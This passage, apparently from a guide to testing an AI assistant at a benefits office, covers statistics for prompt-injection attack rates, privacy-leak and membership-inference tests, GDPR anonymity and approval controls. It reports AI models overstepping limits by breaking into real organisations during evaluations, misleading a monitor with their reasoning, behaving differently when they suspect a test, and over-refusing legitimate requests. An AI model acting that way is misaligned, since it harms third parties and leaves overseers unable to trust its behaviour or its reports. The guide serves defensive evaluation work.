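Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the effect. The expected measured rate is the true success rate times the share of successes that the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly flags. When successes are rare, even a good judge can flag more failures than successes. Suppose that 8 of the office's 400 attempts succeed, which is 2 per cent, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures. It will flag about seven successes and about eight failures, and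 the office will report a success rate of 3.8 per cent.

The judge's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. An office comparing two suppliers therefore needs to check the judge separately on each supplier's system.

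People can read every attempt that the judge flags, which removes most false alarms. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with hundreds of failures. To estimate how many the judge misses, evaluators can give it examples that people have already identified as successes and count how many it flags. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a program that detects models cheating in its tests, and still presents the resulting counts as lower bounds.

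### What the numbers allow

Twelve of the office's 400 attempts succeed, a rate of 3 per cent, and people have confirmed all twelve. Another 400 attempts would probably give a slightly different count, and a confidence interval shows how much the rate could vary by chance. The 95 per cent interval here runs from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, using Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small rates than the standard formula. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so if real attackers write better letters than the assessors did, the true rate could be far outside it.

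An attacker who makes fifty independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all fifty fail is 0.97^50, or 22 per cent. The two ends of the interval give 58 and 93 per cent, so a test of 400 attempts leaves a good deal of doubt about how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

Suppose the office improves the assistant and then sees no successful attacks in 300 attempts. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because at that rate all 300 attempts would fail about one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound. Where a rule sets a numerical pass mark, assessors need to know whether it applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound.

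The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show about rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a harmful response occurs once in a thousand attempts, 520 prompts will produce no failure 59 per cent of the time. It takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that to 5 per cent. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. A clean result on 520 prompts would be strong evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred, because that rate would produce a clean result only about once in 200 times.

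A clean result also means little if the attacks were too weak to work on any system. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attacks on a system known to be vulnerable. The benefits office could run its letters on an old version of the assistant with none of the protections. If no attack succeeds there either, the letters are too weak to show whether the current assistant is secure.

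Sometimes the office doesn't have to rely on counting. If the assessors repeat the leak test with the restricted login and none of 200 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. But they can also check directly that the assistant can't open another claimant's record, which is much better evidence than any feasible number of letters.

### When attempts are not independent

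The assessors look again at their twelve successes and find that two of the 40 letters produced all of them, each in six of its ten runs. Because runs of the same letter tend to have similar results, ten of them give less evidence about letters in general than single runs of ten different letters would. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per letter, and ρ measures how similar the runs of one letter are, from 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different letters to 1 if they are identical. For the office, ρ is about 0.56 and the divisor about 6, so the 400 attempts provide roughly as much evidence as 66 independent ones. Counting letters instead gives 2 successes in 40, or 5 per cent, with an interval from about 1.4 to 16.5 per cent.

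An attacker who writes fifty different letters, each as likely to work as the assessors' letters were on average, still has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who picks one letter and sends it fifty times has only about a 5 per cent chance, because that letter has to be a good one. An attacker who learns from each reply could do better than either.

Published results follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, 25 of them would have produced at least one success 99 per cent of the time, but even 200 attempts did so only 78.6 per cent of the time. The model probably resisted every attempt in some test cases and gave way quickly in others.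 In a restricted coding environment, it resisted all 200 attempts.

Kaur also warns about the opposite error. A red teamer who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. The competitions have a milder version of this problem. Dziemian and colleagues give an interval of 4.68 to 4.96 per cent for agents that use tools. An interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts were independent, but a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results.

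### What current models achieve

The best models of 2026 resist planted instructions much better than those of a year or two earlier. In a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of the same kind, in a system card, a document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model.

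Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as an agent that uses a web browser. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Dividing three by 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent, so about one scenario in 43 could still be vulnerable, even if real attackers were no better than the testers. The result also depends on two safeguards outside the model, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions, so an office that rents the model without them can't expect the same result. Without the safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5, another Claude model.

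Results still vary widely between suppliers. In December 2026 Gray Swan's public tracker listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3 per cent on attacks with planted or hostile instructions, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 per cent and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Results for a single model also vary with the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The benefits office should look for figures on attacks through tools and outside content, since its attackers never use the chat.

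The effort experts need to break a system's safeguards is another measure of progress. A December 2025 UK government summary of the AI Security Institute's work reports that the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

### Measuring the loss of normal usefulness

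An assistant that refuses to read any letter resists every attack hidden in one, so assessors also run ordinary work through the system with and without each defence, and report the drop in performance next to the attack success rate. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Security and usefulness do not always trade off so directly. Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the version before it, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust.

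The ordinary letters should include some that look suspicious. Claimants do write "please ignore my last letter" or ask the office to send a copy of a decision to a landlord, and a filter that looks for commands may stop these letters. Suppose the office receives 2,000 letters a month, ten of them attacks. A filter that catches nine of the attacks but also holds back 2 per cent of genuine letters will delay about 40 genuine letters a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly a caseworker can release a held letter and how a late payment affects the claimant. The office should set a limit on delayed genuine letters before the tests, as it does for successful attacks.

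### Running the tests safely

Attack tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, in a longer report on the models' behaviour. Irregular, an outside company, had built all four exercises. In each, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

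Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target. It found a real company with the same name and attacked it in four separate runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

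Nobody noticed the January incident at the time. Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every possible route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs live.

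Misconfiguration only partly explains the incidents. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September Anthropic no longer trusted that reasoning. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to the models' reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of the evidence. In a related incident, UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity test. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

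The benefits office's assistant is not an attacker, and the letters in its test contain requests for false summaries, not break-ins. But an automated attacker is a model with instructions to attack, so the same precautions apply if the assessors use one. The assessors need written authorisation from everyone whose systems the test could touch, including the software company, the AI company and the firm that hosts the office's email. The authorisation should name the systems, dates and kinds of attack, and the automated attacker's instructions should include the same limits.

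The test copy should contain only made-up records, send its email to a server that delivers nothing, and have no other outside connection. Before the first attack, the assessors try to reach an outside address from inside the copy, because a diagram that shows no connection doesn't prove there is none. They also write stop rules, the conditions for ending the test at once. For the office these might be a message to a real address, contact with a system that is not on the list, a real claimant's name in the output, or spending above a fixed limit. Someone with the power to stop the test has to watch it. A program that reads the model's reasoning afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

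### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the same round of tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Part of that improvement may be real and part may come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, but the percentages don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside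 the findings on test awareness.

The bias can run in either direction. A model that suspects a trap may refuse a planted instruction that it would follow in ordinary work, which makes the measured rate too low. But in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. They might not have done so in a real one, in which case the test overstates the danger. As Kaur points out, a positive control does not solve the problem, because the vulnerable model that assessors use for comparison may not react to the test in the same way.

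The benefits office can at least make its test hard to recognise by giving the made-up claimants plausible names and histories and mixing the attack letters with ordinary ones. The assessors can also run some letters twice, once in a realistic setting and once with obvious signs of a test. If the rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on the setting, and the office should put less weight on the measured rate. Where the supplier provides the model's reasoning, the assessors can count how often it refers to a test, although the reasoning does not include everything that affects the model's output.

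This is a reason to base the verdict on protections that work the same way whether or not the model detects a test, such as the restricted login and the software-compiled list of received documents. A low attack success rate is a weaker reason to let the assistant run, and the assessors should record it with the model version, the attackers they used and any sign that the model detected the test.

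## Testing whether the system leaks personal data

The benefits office's letters tested whether somebody could manipulate the assistant into doing harm. Personal data can also leak without an attack, for example if the assistant answers a claimant from the wrong file. The model itself can leak personal data if the provider trained it on old letters. Finding these leaks requires different tests, and data protection law sets part of the standard for judging the results.

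### What experiments can show and what only records can

If the city is in the EU, the office has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Purpose limitation requires it to state that purpose when it collects the data and bars it from later using the data for something incompatible. The security principle requires it to protect the data against unauthorised access and loss. The GDPR does not require anonymity, but it does not apply to data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular person.

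Assessors can test security and anonymity by experiment, because both amount to a prediction that certain people won't be able to get certain information. To check purpose limitation, they have to read the notices the office gave claimants, its contract with the provider and the provider's list of training data, because a model behaves the same whether the office collected its training letters to pay benefits or to develop software. To check data minimisation, they need records to see which fields the assistant receives and an experiment to see whether it needs them. They could remove medical history from the test records and compare the drafts on housing claims. If the drafts are as good as before, the office has no reason to supply the history for those claims.

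The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, describes its plan, explains why the plan is necessary, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and the measures to address those risks. An office that runs a whole city's income and medical records through a language model would almost certainly need an assessment, and the threat model and test results belong in it.

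The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advises them on what to look for when a developer says its model is anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says the developer's files should ideally include the impact assessment or the reasons for not doing one, the threat model, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly.

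### A record reaches the wrong person

Limiting the assistant to the sender's own record works only if the office's software identifies the sender correctly. If two claimants are called Maria Santos and the software picks the wrong one, the assistant's reply will accurately describe the other claimant's income. None of the attack letters would have exposed this fault.

To test for leaks, the assessors fill the test copy with made-up claimants, including people with the same name, a father and son at one address, and a separated couple who have not updated their details. Each record contains values that appear nowhere else, such as an invented employer or a rent of 617.43 euros. The assessors send in ordinary letters, and a program searches every draft, email and log entry for values from any record but the right one. They also log in as a caseworker and ask about claims the caseworker has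 no right to see.

A match proves a leak, but the program would miss one if the assistant wrote something like "just over 600 a month", so people should also read a sample of the messages. If 1,000 letters produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, by the same rule of thumb as for attacks. For an office that receives 2,000 letters a month, that would mean up to six misdirected replies a month. The office can reduce this risk by matching letters on the claim number instead of the name and sending doubtful cases to a caseworker.

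### The model repeats its training text

If the provider trained the assistant further on the correspondence archive, the model may have memorised claimants' personal data. The provider can test for this by giving the model the opening lines of archived letters and checking whether it continues with the real name, address or debt.

Much of a debt letter is standard wording that any model could complete, so the test needs a comparison. Before training, the provider sets aside 1,000 letters at random. After training, it prompts the model with the openings of these letters and of 1,000 letters used in training, and counts only continuations with correct personal details. If the model gets the debt right for 12 of the training letters and none of the others, it has almost certainly memorised people's debts. If the counts are 12 and 11, it is probably guessing common amounts.

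*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French data protection authority (CNIL), lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data. The office's archive has several of them. It is full of names and exact dates, and it contains unusual cases, which models tend to memorise first, and duplicates, since one claimant may have received the same reminder six times. Further training on personal data is also a sign. The CNIL warns that a model with none of these signs may still have memorised something. A quick test can prove memorisation by extracting training text, but extracting nothing does not rule it out.

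The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports in which it has replaced the patients' identities with codes. Simple questions to the model extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop testing there, but it must then assume that simple attacks could extract the medical reports too. It can instead try harder attacks to find out how difficult the reports are to extract, which affects the safeguards it will need.

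### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This can reveal personal information even if the attacker never extracts the record. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, give the example of a dataset about the members of a rowing club, where anyone who can tell that Alex is in the data knows that Alex belongs to the club. Similarly, if the benefits office's archive consists of letters about overpayments, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's letter is in it knows that the neighbour owed the office money.

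The attack works because a language model assigns a probability to every fragment of a letter, and it tends to give a letter from its training data a higher probability than a similar letter it has never processed. Plain wording gets a high probability from any model, so strong attacks also train reference models on comparable data without the letter and compare their probabilities for the letter with those of the model being tested.

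The attack is hard for an ordinary claimant because it requires a copy of the letter or a good guess at its wording, and somebody who can only write to the office never sees the probabilities. However, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that attacks can succeed even against services that return only a label. The provider has the model, so it can test the stronger version of the attack.

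The provider scores the 1,000 training letters and the 1,000 it set aside, and flags every letter that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training letters it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of set-aside letters it flags. If the model leaks nothing, the two rates will be about equal at any threshold.

Average accuracy over all the letters can hide the people most at risk. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 training letters and 1,000 others. Attack A flags 55 per cent of the training letters and 45 per cent of the others, so it classifies 55 per cent of letters correctly. Attack B confidently flags 20 training letters and one of the others, and guesses at random on the rest, so it is right 50.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose an attacker tries both on 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom had letters in the training data. Attack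 A flags 550 of those 1,000 people along with 44,550 others, so about one flag in 80 is correct. Attack B confidently flags about 20 of them along with 99 others, so about one in six is correct. Attack B is therefore the greater threat, at least to those 20 people. Brännvall and colleagues suggest reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) for this reason. For attack B, that is a TPR of 2 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent.

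Such low rates are hard to measure. With 1,000 set-aside letters, an FPR of 0.1 per cent is a single letter, so the threshold depends on the one that happens to score highest. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Among 1,000 training records it will flag about one by chance, and a few more flags would not stand out, so it can miss a leak that affects several people in every thousand. They call this level the test's detection limit, and want testers to establish it beforehand on cases with a known amount of leakage, as makers of medical diagnostic tests already do. The provider could start with a positive control, such as a model it has deliberately overtrained on the same letters.

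Even a well-validated test provides little information about one named claimant. If Maria Santos later asks the office to erase her data, a result averaged over 2,000 letters can't show whether the model has retained any of it. Once the provider deletes the archive, nobody can repeat the test.

### Differential privacy

Attack tests find only the leaks that the chosen attacks can exploit. Differential privacy, a property of the training procedure, limits how much the model can depend on any one person's data, and this limit holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's effect during training and adding random noise.

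Take two sets of training data that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other does not. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

P(model in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the person) + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

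A limit on membership inference follows directly. The attacker examines the model and decides whether the person was in the data. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer yes. The probability of a yes is the TPR if the person was in the data and the FPR if not, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the TPR cannot exceed 2.718 × 0.1 per cent, or about 0.27 per cent, plus the negligible δ. An attacker who wrongly flags one in 1,000 outsiders as being in the training data will correctly identify fewer than three in 1,000 of the people who are in it. The limit is 0.74 per cent at ε = 2 and 5.5 per cent at ε = 4. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the formula gives 298 per cent, so it no longer limits the TPR. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97 per cent.

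Developers still choose large values of ε because small ones can make a large model's predictions too imprecise to use. Brännvall and colleagues add that the actual leakage may be far below the limit ε sets. This is plausible because the limit has to hold for the worst possible dataset and the best possible attacker. But a provider with ε = 8 is then relying on its attack tests rather than the guarantee to show that the model is safe.

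Buyers can easily misread such guarantees. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy only makes identification less likely, to a stated degree. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations that have to judge such promises, and uses the word "hazards" for the ways a deployment can go wrong.

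A guarantee that covers single letters can protect a person less than its ε suggests. If it protects each letter at ε = 1 and a claimant has 30 letters in the archive, the claimant's protection could be as weak as ε = 30. Retraining on the same archive can also weaken the guarantee. If the provider retrains every quarter at ε = 1, the total ε after a year could be as high as 4. The office should therefore ask for ε and δ, the unit covered (a letter or a person), and the number of models the provider has trained on the archive. It will also have to justify the values itself, because Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set any.

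### Checking a guarantee with planted records

A mathematical proof of differential privacy covers the procedure as designed, so a programming mistake can still break the guarantee. Auditors look for such mistakes by planting records, often called canaries. The provider writes 2,000 made-up letters, adds a random half of them to the training data, and then attacks the finished model to find out which ones it was trained on. The test also needs no real claimants' data, whereas testing with real letters would itself use personal data and need a legal basis.

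Rearranging the inequality turns the result into evidence about ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the attack flags 100 of the 1,000 planted letters that went in and 10 of the 1,000 that stayed out. The rates are 10 and 1 per cent, and the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a promise of ε = 1 looks false. Taking the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for each rate lowers the figure to about 1.5, which is still above 1. (All the letters went into one training run and may affect one another, so a formal audit needs more careful statistics.)

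An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, because a weak attack will find nothing even in a faulty system. The number of planted letters also limits what an audit can show. If the attack flags none of the 1,000 letters that were left out, its true false positive rate could still be 0.3 per cent, so even an attack that caught every included letter would show only that ε is at least about 5.8. An audit of this size therefore couldn't refute a claim of ε = 8. Brännvall and colleagues note that NIST's publications discuss audits without explaining how to validate them.

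### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it. If it isn't, everyone who supplies or uses it may have duties, such as having a legal basis and informing the people concerned. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In December the EDPB answered that it does not always, and told authorities to decide case by case.

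Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data, such as a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. For any other model to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood both of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the data, not just on average, and against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

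The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether the training method limits memorisation, whether audits confirm that the developer followed its own plan, and which attacks the developer has tested. None of these checks is conclusive. In the EDPB's view, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the system resists those attacks. Poor documentation can be enough for a claim to fail, because an authority that can't confirm from the documents that the measures work may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

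The benefits office's model is not anonymous if it reproduces 12 people's debts, even if it reveals nothing from the other letters. If the extraction test had found nothing, the provider would still need to argue that someone who stole a copy of the model couldn't extract data that the testers missed. The EDPB doesn't define "insignificant" as a number, so a test result alone can't show that a model is anonymous. The simplest option for the office is a contract that forbids training on the archive.

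Even then, the office has other duties. The AI company probably trained the rented model on public text that contained personal data. If the model isn't anonymous, the EDPB expects the office to check appropriately that the company did not build it unlawfully, and in more detail where the risks are greater. The GDPR also covers the letters and case records that the assistant reads every day, whether or not the model is anonymous.

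### Later guidance and tools

The CNIL based its procedure for developers on the EDPB's opinion. It expects attack tests on most models trained on personal data. It also accepts that the use of a system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it is not anonymous, if users cannot reach or copy the model and safeguards such as restricted access and altered outputs make the likelihood of extracting personal data insignificant. In that case, the provider must always run attack tests on the whole system and document the results.

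The CNIL also covers the case where the analysis turns out to be wrong and somebody extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model. The provider must then consider whether this is a data breach, and notify the CNIL within 72 hours if it is likely to put people at risk. A provider that analysed the model carefully and reacted properly may not be at fault, but the CNIL can still require it to retrain or remove the model, depending on how serious the incident is.

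Few organisations have the skills to run these attacks. In June 2025 the CNIL, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise unit PEReN and a research project led by the computing institute Inria started PANAME, an 18-month project to build a software library for privacy tests on AI models. According to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, the tests are hard to run because the methods are scattered across research papers, the code is mostly experimental, and there is no standard procedure. Volunteers were to start in April 2026. A shared library should make providers' results easier to compare.

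The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, update advice from 2014. Consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB proposes three criteria for judging whether data is anonymous. No Record Isolation means that no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can match a record to data about the same person elsewhere. No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person that depends on that person's data. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, and data that fails one needs further analysis.

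The No Inference criterion matters most for AI models. When nobody can trace how a model reached a conclusion about someone, the EDPB suggests producing a second version without that person's records. If both versions suggest that Maria Santos is in debt, the conclusion comes from general patterns among people like her. If only the version with her letters does, it comes from her data. Brännvall and colleagues observe that differential privacy and membership inference rest on the same comparison. Retraining a large model for each claimant would cost far too much, so in practice assessors will have to rely on one of those two methods. But the draft does not mention differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues criticise the draft for not explaining how to design or validate a test.

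### "Singling out" as mathematics

Recital 26 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage, mentions singling out as one way to identify a person but does not define it. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) proposes a mathematical definition, so that people could prove or disprove that a technique makes data anonymous.

A predicate is a description that either fits or doesn't fit each row of a dataset, and it isolates someone if it fits exactly one row. No technique can guarantee that nobody will be able to isolate a row after seeing the published data, because an attacker can often do it without seeing the data. In a dataset of 365 random people, the guess "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with probability 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37 per cent. For this reason, *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) criticises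 the regulators' 2014 advice for equating singling out with isolating a row.

Cohen and Nissim therefore compare an attacker's success rate with how often an equally precise description would fit exactly one person by chance. "Born on 15 March, vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist" would almost never fit exactly one person in a group of 365 by chance. An attacker who isolates people with descriptions like that even 10 per cent of the time must have learned something from the published data. A technique is secure against predicate singling out if no attacker can use its output to do significantly better than chance. The benefits office's model could fail this test without revealing a name, for example if it let somebody work out that one claimant owed exactly 4,212.17 euros and repaid it in 19 instalments.

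Cohen and Nissim proved that differential privacy meets this definition and that k-anonymity does not. K-anonymity is an older technique that blurs a table until each row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The blurred descriptions often fit only k people in the dataset, and an attacker who then guesses a further detail can narrow the k people down to one about 37 per cent of the time. In 2014 the regulators had concluded nearly the opposite, writing that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not".

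Cohen and Nissim concede that this disagreement may raise doubts about whether they have captured what the regulators meant. They respond that they deliberately chose a weak attacker, who knows only the published data, so a technique that fails against this attacker would also fail against the better-informed ones the law is meant to guard against. Failure is therefore a good reason to distrust a technique, but a pass gives little assurance that it is safe, and they show that two techniques that each pass can fail when someone combines their outputs.

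The EDPB's 2026 draft raises a harder objection because it distinguishes isolating a record from singling out a person. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) explains that, under this distinction, singling out also requires matching the isolated record to an individual by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Cohen and Nissim's definition doesn't require this match, so a description that fits one row counts against a technique even if nobody could connect it to a living person. Under the draft, k-anonymity might be adequate where recipients know little else about the people in the data.

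At an event on which the EDPB (2026) reported, some participants asked it to reconsider singling out as a criterion, while others replied that an online identifier is enough to target someone with advertising. In practice, a unique record can be easy to link to a person. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examined the European Commission's measures for anonymising Google search data that competitors would receive. About 44 per cent of the search records were unique, and simple attacks that could be automated re-identified some of the people behind them.

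## Deciding whether the system may run, and when to test again

In the benefits office's test, 12 of 400 attempts made the assistant report a missing document as received. Whether that 3 per cent is acceptable depends on how much harm each successful attempt would do and how many attempts the office should expect. The office compares both with limits it set before the test.

### Rating harm and likelihood

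Since the earlier changes, the assistant can open only the sender's record and email only the address on that claimant's file. But it still sends routine email without review. A fraudster could write in Maria Santos's name and hide an instruction in the letter. The real Santos would then get an email from the office's genuine address, telling her to repay 300 euros into the fraudster's account. A claimant could use the same trick to get a receipt for a payslip that never arrived. The office can withdraw a false receipt, but it probably can't get the 300 euros back.

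The assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the success rate by the expected number of attacks. At ten attacks a month, a 3 per cent success rate means three or four successes a year. The interval counted by letter instead of by run was 1.4 to 16.5 per cent, which gives 2 to 20 successes a year. The assessors tested for false summaries, so they are assuming that letters produce false emails about as often as false summaries. Ten attacks a month is also a guess, and it could be far too low if somebody publishes a letter that works. Two of the assessors' letters each succeeded in six runs out of ten, so ten people copying one of them would succeed about six times.

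The office had set two limits. It accepts less than one successful attack a year where it can't undo the harm, even at the unfavourable end of the interval, and up to 25 a year where a caseworker can correct the mistake. False summaries stay within the second limit, provided that caseworkers also get the software's own list of documents received. Unreviewed email exceeds the first limit even at the favourable end. To meet that limit by making the model more resistant, the office would need an attack success rate below about 0.8 per cent, and showing that would take about 360 different letters without a success.

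### Removing the permission, asking a person or adding a filter

The office could take away the assistant's permission to send email. Ordinary software would then send receipts and requests for missing documents from fixed templates, so no text from a letter could reach an unreviewed message. This protection would hold no matter how often the model is fooled. But caseworkers would have to handle any routine reply that the templates don't cover, and somebody may restore the permission when the backlog grows. Fraudsters could also target the longer drafts that caseworkers already review.

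A second option is to have a caseworker approve every routine email. People are poor at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with its programming tool, which normally asks the user for permission to run a command. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was making the case for an automatic alternative, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for,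 stopping about 60 per cent. If caseworkers perform somewhere between these two results, the office's three or four successes a year would fall to between one and three, which is still over the limit.

The design of the approval screen also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. The office's screen should therefore show who will receive an email and what it asks them to do. Even then, a caseworker can approve two steps that look harmless but are harmful together. For example, a fraudster could report a new email address for Maria Santos and, a week later, ask for a copy of her latest decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)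 sets out a study of screens that link each request to earlier actions, with 80 volunteers making 12 decisions each.

The third option is a filter that checks each outgoing email and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's filter blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In a separate test, it missed 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it. With miss rates like these, the office could expect less than one false email a year, or one or two at the unfavourable end of the interval. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a letter that fools the assistant is no more likely than others to fool the filter, whereas an attacker who knows about the filter will write letters to fool both. Filters can also fail in unexpected ways. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's filter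 let an agent start a malicious program and then blocked the command meant to stop it.

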